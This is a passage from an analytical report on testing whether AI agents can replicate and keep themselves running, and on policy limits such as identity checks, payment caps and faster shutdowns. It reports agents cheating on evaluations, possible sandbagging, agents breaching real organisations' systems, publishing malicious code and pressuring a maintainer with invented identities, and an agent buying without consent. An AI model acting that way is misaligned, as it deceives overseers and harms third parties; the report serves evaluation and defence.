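Some runs will end before all three faults have occurred. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, handles a similar problem by scoring an agent's recovery only if the agent has suffered a setback. In the upkeep test, suppose 24 of 60 runs lose the server to an unpaid bill before the crash is due, and 27 of the other 36 recover from the crash. The agent's crash-recovery rate is 75% (27 of 36), not 45% (27 of 60). The 24 runs that lost the server still count as failures for the month as a whole.

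### Testing each fault and the whole month

A component test of the crash starts from a saved, healthy server and introduces only that fault. If the agent repairs 90% of failed payments, 80% of expired credentials and 90% of crashes, multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 65% for the month. The component tests also show that replacing the credential is the weakest step.

Now suppose that only 40% of the full runs pass. This could happen because the credential that expired also opened the agent's inbox, so the agent never saw the payment notice. No component test would include that combination. Component tests can also underestimate the pass rate for full runs, because an agent that responds to its first fault by writing a script to check the website every hour may find the later faults easier.

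A full run alone is just as incomplete, because an agent that fails partway, as Qwen3.5-35B did in Palisade's test, never attempts the later steps.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, combines the two kinds of measurement in one run. It runs a hidden check after each stage of the work and another on the complete feature at the end. It doesn't undo failed stages or report them to the agent, so the agent has to build on its own mistakes. The upkeep test should do the same. If an agent gets the website running with a clumsy repair that will fail at the next restart, the repair should stay.

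Three faults can occur in six orders, so running each order ten times takes 60 runs. If the runs in which the credential expires first go much worse than the others, the evaluator has found the kind of interaction that multiplication does not capture.

### Measuring how much help an agent needs

A failed milestone doesn't show whether the agent nearly succeeded or had no idea what to do. In Google DeepMind's 2024 self-proliferation tests, Phuong and colleagues therefore measured how much help an agent needed from a human expert to get past the point where it was stuck. They expressed this help in bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An expert who picks the best of eight equally likely actions proposed by the model supplies three bits.

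Measuring how much help an agent needs with a step gives some warning of how easily that step could stop being an obstacle. Two agents that lose their server to an unpaid bill both have a pass rate of zero, even if one pays as soon as an expert suggests checking the inbox and the other needs the expert to dictate every click on the billing page. A single extra line in the first agent's instructions might remove its problem. The worm experiment is a good precedent, because installation stopped being a serious obstacle once the researchers had written tools for it.

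Measuring how much expert help an agent needs is less reliable for estimating its unaided success rate. In principle, an agent that needs three bits of help should find the right action about one time in eight. But this estimate treats every action the expert passed over as a failure, although some of them might have worked. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimates success even more than the milestone method does.

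Runs with expert help also need separate records, so that nobody overlooks the help, as many readers of the TaskRabbit story did.

### What do 60 attempts show?

Suppose the agent fails all 60 runs. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. With ten failures in ten attempts, the upper bound would be 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. When the number of attempts is large, three divided by that number is a good approximation of the bound.

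A bound of 5% would be comforting if the agent had only one chance, but much less so if it can make copies of itself. At a success rate of 4.9%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 independent copies gets through the month.

The evaluator also has to make sure that the attempts are independent. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents in supposedly separate runs shared what METR calls an unsanctioned message board. If the agents in the upkeep test could leave notes for one another, 60 failures might reflect one bad idea that they all copied. Even if the attempts are independent, the 5% bound applies only to this simulated hosting company, not to all hosting companies.

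An evaluator may need fewer than sixty attempts if the agent does well. Ten passes in the first ten runs would already put the success rate above 74% with 95% confidence. AISI has released a tool, described in *Optimal stopping*, that ends testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The underlying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten attempts at each. The method stops less readily with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. This is appropriate here because, after 20 failures in 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be 14%.

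Before the first run, the evaluator should write down what each result would mean. For the upkeep test, a reasonable plan would be:

- With no passes, keep treating upkeep as a likely bottleneck for this model and repeat the test on the next one.
- With between one and 29 passes, accept that the model has the ability and study how its success rate changes with more computing or more copies.
- With 30 passes or more, stop treating these faults as a bottleneck. At a success rate of one half, three independent copies would have an 88% chance that at least one lasts the month.

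The cut-off of 30 is a judgement, and someone worried about large populations of agents would set it much lower. The main reason to fix it in advance is to prevent an evaluator, or a developer about to release a model, from choosing a cut-off that the model falls below.

### More computing, higher scores

An agent can run out of tokens and fail a task it could otherwise have completed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by giving models token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. They also summarised earlier text when a model's context window filled up, and let models submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget, and newer models generally scored higher with large budgets than older ones.

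AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short cyber tests were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks they could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of human work to 14. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished the 32-step simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

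Extra compute doesn't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work. An agent looking after a website can load the page and see whether it works, so testing it with a small compute budget would probably understate its ability.

For the upkeep test, a cap of 100 million tokens per run would be a sensible start. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's listed price, a run that reached the cap would cost $18, and 60 such runs would cost $1,080. The evaluator should plot the pass rate against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at 100 million, the score is only a lower bound and the cap should be raised. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on the same principle.

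The cost of each success also matters, as it does in Rodriguez and colleagues' work on cyberattacks. An agent that spends $500 on tokens to rescue a $20 server has shown skill but could not support itself that way for long.

The feedback a protocol gives the model can also change its score. In one of two conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. A hosting company sends invoices and warnings but doesn't tell customers whether they have diagnosed a crash correctly. The replica should therefore send the same messages as a real company and no others.

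### Cheating

Agents sometimes get a good result by exploiting the test. METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model had, among other things, extracted hidden source code that gave away an expected answer. METR analysed its results in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
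|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which can understate ability because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks.

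GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. Every model that AISI examined for cheating in its cyber tests also attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1% of runs. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal what they had done, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating.

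In the upkeep test, changing the simulated clock or editing the record of hourly checks would be cheating. Other unexpected solutions are harder to classify. Suppose the agent ignores the unpaid bill and moves the website to a free server that the replica also offers. This breaks the rule about repairing all three faults, but a real agent could do the same thing, much as Claude Opus 4.6 switched to a free model when its paid account was empty. The evaluator should record this as a different branch of the tree. If a trick works only because the hosting company is simulated, the evaluator should fix the flaw and run the test again, because the result is not evidence about the real world.

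### Refusals and deliberate failure

Counting refusals as failures would have hidden much of Qwen3.5-122B's ability in Palisade's test, where it often refused. When AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its tests, it found quality problems that included refusals and faulty tools. It has warned elsewhere that bugs can make a pass rate understate what an agent can do. Evaluators should read the transcripts and report runs with refusals or bugs separately.

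The upkeep test should produce few refusals if the instructions only ask the agent to keep a website running. Telling the agent that it is a rogue AI hiding from its developer would probably produce many more, and the test would then measure propensity as well as capability. For tests where refusals are unavoidable, a developer can supply a version of the model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

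A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need to suspect that it was being tested, and some agents can work that out. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. AISI put an agent in a closed environment on its own research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. These findings show that models have the awareness that sandbagging requires, but not that any model has used it to hide an ability.

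The evaluator can look for odd patterns, such as an agent that repairs difficult crashes but never pays a simple bill, and can also train the model on similar tasks. A sudden jump in the score after a little training suggests that the model already had the ability, whereas long training may have taught it. Qwen3.5-9B improved on CAPTCHAs after training on thousands of puzzles, so its improvement is weak evidence either way.

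*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success in a test conclusively establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. That is still true when the system passes without cheating. But given the results of 2026, an evaluator has to rule out cheating before relying on a pass, and rule out refusals, bugs, small budgets and sandbagging before relying on a failure.

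### Real providers as test objects

The most realistic test of a Know Your Customer check would use a real bank, but an evaluator can't lawfully send an agent to open an account there under a false identity. Other platforms may forbid automated accounts or deceptive conduct in their terms of service. ClawBench uses live websites and blocks the final request, which avoids completing a transaction but also ends the test before the provider responds. An evaluator needs that response to tell whether the agent passed an identity check.

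Several evaluations in 2026 reached real organisations' systems anyway. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised a real company and carried on.

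One of these runs is also rare evidence about mundane steps on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a software package, but it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money to pay for a number, and all of them failed. Eventually it found a free email service, opened the account and published malicious code, which ran on 15 real systems before the website removed it about an hour later.

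Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number, but that step was not a bottleneck because another route was available. A replica with only one email provider would have recorded this run as a failure. A single run can't establish a success rate, but this one shows how a replica can understate an agent's ability by leaving out alternatives that exist in the world.

Anthropic revised its account in September. It reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and dropped its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now thinks the models discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not indicated behaviour this severe.

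AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

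In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so those runs were no longer independent.

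Agents went out of scope partly because some prompts were wrong and led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the incidents at different organisations had different causes but that in every case nobody was monitoring the agents properly. Such incidents are at least not universal. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

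AISI now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that the intended solution works. The upkeep test can follow all of this with little extra effort. It needs no live internet connection, the instructions can list exactly which systems the agent may touch, and the human technicians will have shown that the task is possible.

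In a sealed test, the agent can use only the alternatives that the test's designers thought of. The designers can reduce this problem by simulating several hosting companies, email services and payment methods with different rules, and by adding any others that agents look for in early runs.

The best way to test identity checks is probably to work with a provider. A bank or hosting company could let agents apply to a separate copy of its sign-up system, using invented customers and documents, while its fraud staff reviewed the applications as usual. The provider would have consented, no real account would open, and the test would include the human judgement that simulated checks leave out. The result would still cover only one provider, and the staff might be unusually alert if they knew about the test. Mixing in applications from human volunteers, without telling the staff which were which,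 would reduce the effect of that alertness and provide a human baseline.

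## What can developers and governments conclude from the results?

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release based on test results, and governments may have to decide whether banks and cloud companies need new rules. Both can conclude more when a model reliably fails a test than when it passes.

### What a failure shows and what a pass leaves open

If every route to a goal includes a certain step, an agent can't reach the goal more often than it completes that step. An agent that succeeds in restarting a crashed server in 5% of attempts has at most a 5% chance of reaching the goal in the worked tree on a single attempt, however good it is at everything else.

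The same reasoning works for a blocking set. Every route uses at least one step in the set, so if the agent completes those steps with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

P(reaching the goal) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. In the worked tree, if an agent succeeded at most 5% of the time at each of three steps (passing the identity check, getting a machine from a person and taking one over), its overall chance of success would be at most 15%.

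Developers already allow for arguments of this kind. Anthropic expects in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that an early case against sabotage by a misaligned model could rest largely on what the model cannot do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that could show a misaligned model won't cause severe harm.

The argument fails if the tree omits a route, and the limit of 15% applies to one attempt by one copy. The argument also has to hold after later improvements to the harness, such as the installation tools in the worm experiment. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. Such improvements matter most for a downloadable model, because its developer can't withdraw it when somebody builds a better harness.

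The published results do not support such an argument for today's leading models. Agents took over Palisade's deliberately easy targets in most runs. Nobody has published a success rate for real identity checks or tested agents on a month of upkeep.

Passing a capability test does not show whether a model can complete the untested steps, would choose to try, or could get past defences. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to spontaneously. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate in Palisade's test shows that it can install a model on a poorly defended machine when told to. The developer can no longer rely on the model being unable to do the steps it has passed, and needs another safeguard, such as monitoring.

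### Is replication a useful threshold?

The online debate about rogue agents and computing power also covered the purpose of testing for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). One participant argued that showing a model is incapable of ARA is a natural way to rule out most of the direct danger from that model. A second agreed, but only because ARA requires little skill. They said most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power, whereas the more plausible catastrophes involve hacking at or above expert level. The first replied that ARA probably takes the skills of a decent software engineer. The second accepted this but still saw a large gap between ARA and serious danger.

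An AI's failure at an ordinary step rules out only the routes to loss of control that need that step. The view that failing an ARA test is reassuring and passing one is not especially alarming relies on a weak assumption, that an agent which fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones. This is often a fair guess about people, but AI abilities are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while later models lost money running small online businesses.

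Another exception raised in the debate was an agent that is too weak to survive on its own but could still do serious damage with the access its developer gives it. The participant who had treated inability to survive as strong evidence of safety agreed that it was strong evidence only for agents operating independently.

Replication may also matter even if the agents don't cause a catastrophe themselves. One participant guessed that powerful AI systems running loose might make a serious effort to slow down AI development 20% less likely to work. Ordinary AI projects are easier to find and stop because they need human employees.

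### How company policies have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies on which abilities would make them add safeguards or stop development. Over time, both companies have reduced the role of replication in these policies.

| Date | Policy | Treatment of replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Early signs trigger stricter safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Part of a tracked category, "model autonomy" |
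| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | A checkpoint for autonomy replaces the trigger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | A research category |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not among the capability thresholds |

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the policy, quotes Anthropic's original trigger as "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". The company's tests for this ability were fairly general. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) says it replaced the original placeholder tasks with what it considered a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Under the 2024 checkpoint, a model that reached this level would be tested further but would not automatically be subject to stricter safeguards.

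Anthropic's thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A rogue agent might fall under the misalignment threshold, but Anthropic expects that threshold to apply mainly to systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety. An agent that pays for its own computing outside those companies doesn't fit that description well.

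Anthropic gives two reasons for its new approach. One company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors take fewer precautions, and it is too early to specify exactly which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. These reasons apply to every threshold, so they don't explain why Anthropic removed the replication threshold but kept others.

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated ordinary skills and replication on the same autonomy scale. A model rated "medium" if it could reliably acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or completing a freelance job, and "critical" if it could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI would release a model that rated medium with safeguards in place, but would stop developing one that still rated critical.

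The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separated replication from AI self-improvement, which stayed a tracked category. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough, but it would invest in research and might track it later.

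Commentators disagreed about this. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi strongly disliked the change and thought the claim of immaturity was clearly wrong, partly because RepliBench had just suggested that models were close to autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online commentary, welcomed the research categories as an addition to the main ones.

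The results of 2026 weaken OpenAI's case on measurement, since Palisade has now tested a whole replication sequence and found which steps fail. They provide less evidence that replication would cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR estimated that rogue agents might take hundreds of millions of dollars a year through fraud, about a thousandth of OpenAI's dollar threshold. The strongest argument for tracking replication is that harm from agents nobody can shut down would be difficult to remedy.

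OpenAI's definition also leaves a gap. OpenAI counts something as ARA only if it causes severe harm without using abilities from a tracked category. Palisade's agents replicated by hacking, so OpenAI would assess that ability under cybersecurity, a tracked category. An agent that earned money and rented a server would not need to hack anything, so this route of ordinary steps is the most likely to fall outside the tracked categories.

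This may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework after the Hugging Face incident and signs that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. An argument from a blocking set would fit naturally into such a document, as long as the developer also lists the routes it considered.

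METR, whose staff defined ARA in 2023, also came to prioritize general autonomy over a separate replication threshold. A general measure helps compare models and applies to many dangers at once. But it can hide a failure at a single step, like the one that held back OpenAI's earlier models in Palisade's test, and miss how quickly such a failure can disappear. Evaluators who want warning of a sudden jump in capability also need some tests of individual steps.

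Recent laws and codes partly make up for the missing thresholds. California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents developers must deal with, and the EU's code of practice treats it as a systemic risk, as Stix and colleagues explain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with such rules in mind, covers models that evade a developer's or user's controls. A company may therefore have to assess loss of control even if its own policy has no replication threshold.

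### Restricting what agents can use

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues argue that regulators can't yet rely on capability thresholds because researchers haven't agreed which capabilities and propensities loss of control would require, what smaller abilities make them up, or what level of each would be dangerous. Stix and colleagues think a capability-based framework would be ideal if these questions had answers. Until then, they recommend restricting three things that people already control.

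1. Deployment context. Decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, military work and AI research are, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Some deployments should not go ahead.
2. Affordances. Ask whether the task needs each resource or opportunity, and consider everything else the agent could do with it.
3. Permissions. Give the agent only the authorisations it needs, and weigh the benefit of each extra one against the loss of oversight.

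They also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

In one example involving a mundane step, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to get consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but in this case the training failed. A payment system that required the user's approval would have prevented the purchase, whatever the agent tried to do.

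Such restrictions may not last, because companies have commercial reasons to give agents more access. Stix and colleagues expect this to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so they think the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. They consider it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, but they base this conclusion on a theoretical model and give no numerical estimate of the risk.

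The framework's other limitation is that it requires someone to administer the agent. A cautious employer can deny its own agents access to payment cards, but it cannot control what a stranger gives a downloaded model access to.

For agents that someone administers, bottleneck analysis can show which restrictions matter most. In the invented example with two ways to pay for a server, giving the agent a working email account raises its chance of success only from 27% to 34%. Giving it an account that has already passed the identity check raises that chance from 27% to 74%. An employer should be much more careful about granting the verified account, even though both may look like routine office access.

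The analysis can also identify restrictions that achieve little. Withholding an email account from an agent with open internet access may not help, because Claude Mythos 5 found a free email service on its own. Restrictions work best when the agent fails to get the missing item by itself and has no way to proceed without it. Credentials that expire unless a person renews them are promising because they make the agent's upkeep depend on a human decision, but they also interrupt legitimate work whenever somebody forgets to renew them.

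### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

Governments can also make steps harder for agents that nobody administers, most directly by requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. Such a rule is aimed at foreign hackers and AI developers, so it doesn't directly address an AI that applies for an account itself. China has a real-name check for online accounts, but shops advertise accounts that have supposedly already passed it.

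In the example with two ways to pay, checking the agent at every seller reduces its success more than making one seller's check perfect. A perfect check at one seller lowers the agent's success only from 27% to 22%. If the agent instead has to pass a check whichever way it pays, its overall success falls to about 7%, even if it still passes 10% of the time.

Retries could undo most of the check's effect. If the agent could make 20 independent attempts at it, its overall success rate would rise to about 65%. Sellers could limit retries by sharing information about rejected applicants, but then a customer whom one seller rejected by mistake might be unable to rent from any of them.

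Universal checks would also inconvenience students, small firms and people without standard documents, and would give thieves more stores of identity documents to target. A rule could reduce these problems by covering only machines with several specialised processors. Most people who rent a small server for a website would not notice it. The rule would target the agents that need to run large models themselves, and would make it harder to assemble the 1,240 machines in the calculation based on METR's fraud estimate.

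The rule would leave several routes open. An agent could still keep its personality files on a small server and rent its model, unless companies selling access to models also checked their customers. Rules for sellers also wouldn't stop an agent that hijacks machines, runs inside an AI company or has someone willing to host it. If only some countries adopted the rule, sellers in the other countries would be the easiest route.

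### Limits on agents' payments

A bank or card company could cap what an agent spends, or require the account holder to approve larger purchases. A cap of $1,000 a month would rule out renting four H200 processors, which costs about $13,500 at the median price. The agent could still afford a small server and about five billion tokens from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its listed price. Spending caps therefore restrict agents that run a large model themselves much more than agents that pay to use a hosted one.

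This would slow down honest businesses. One reason to give a purchasing job to an agent is to avoid approving each purchase, and GPT-6.2 Astra already asked for human help 21 times in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial. A cap set by the account holder would cause less trouble than a legal limit, since a company could raise it for an agent that buys expensive equipment. But an account holder who wants to set an agent loose could also raise it.

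Card limits also don't apply to a cryptocurrency wallet. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, so a government could require them to do so when an investigator identifies a rogue agent's wallet. But someone would have to find the wallet first, and freezing the wrong one could leave an innocent owner unable to pay their bills. Limits on payments also don't stop an agent from running on hijacked machines, and they do little to stop someone from hosting the agent and paying its bills.

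### Identity systems for agents

An identity system for agents would give each agent a credential that websites can verify, linked to a person or company responsible for the agent. AP2's signed records already do something similar for individual purchases, and *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further by proposing that every copy of an agent be registered.

These systems are useful for agents with responsible owners. A shop could accept an agent's order knowing whom to contact if something went wrong, and an investigator could trace a misbehaving agent to its owner. A developer could also revoke an agent's credential, which might stop a copy of the agent from using services that require one.

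They are much less effective against an agent with no owner, which can visit a website without a credential and look like any other visitor. The website can exclude it only by turning away everyone without a credential, so people would also need credentials to show that they weren't unregistered agents. This would add little to the existing checks for opening a bank account, but it would end much of the anonymity that people now have when they read websites or open email accounts.

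Owners of legitimate agents also need a reason to identify them. About one in five websites in the cloaking study refused an agent that declared itself as AI. If registration mostly leads to refusals, owners will have a reason to avoid it, and websites will learn very little from a missing credential. It might be more practical to require credentials only for a few actions, such as renting several processors at once. That would keep most of the web open, but agents could still use the same routes that identity checks on buyers of computing power leave open.

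### Shutting agents down sooner

These checks all act mainly at the start of a route. Upkeep is the only requirement that every route shares, so shortening how long an agent can keep running affects more routes than these checks do. Hosting companies can review suspicious accounts faster, companies can patch and clean hijacked machines, and AI developers can cancel the credentials of agents that exceed their instructions.

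In the earlier example, each copy of an agent had a 5% chance of being shut down each day. Doubling that to 10% cuts a single copy's chance of lasting 30 days from 21% to 4%. With 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one lasts 30 days falls from over 99% to about 58%. Closing accounts that several copies share would reduce that chance further.

Companies that suspend accounts sooner will act on weaker evidence and suspend more legitimate customers. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would limit the harm to those customers. An AI agent could also appeal, so the reviewer would need to check who is appealing. A hosting company could reserve the fastest suspensions for accounts that control many machines, because a rogue agent could do more with such an account and fewer ordinary customers have one.
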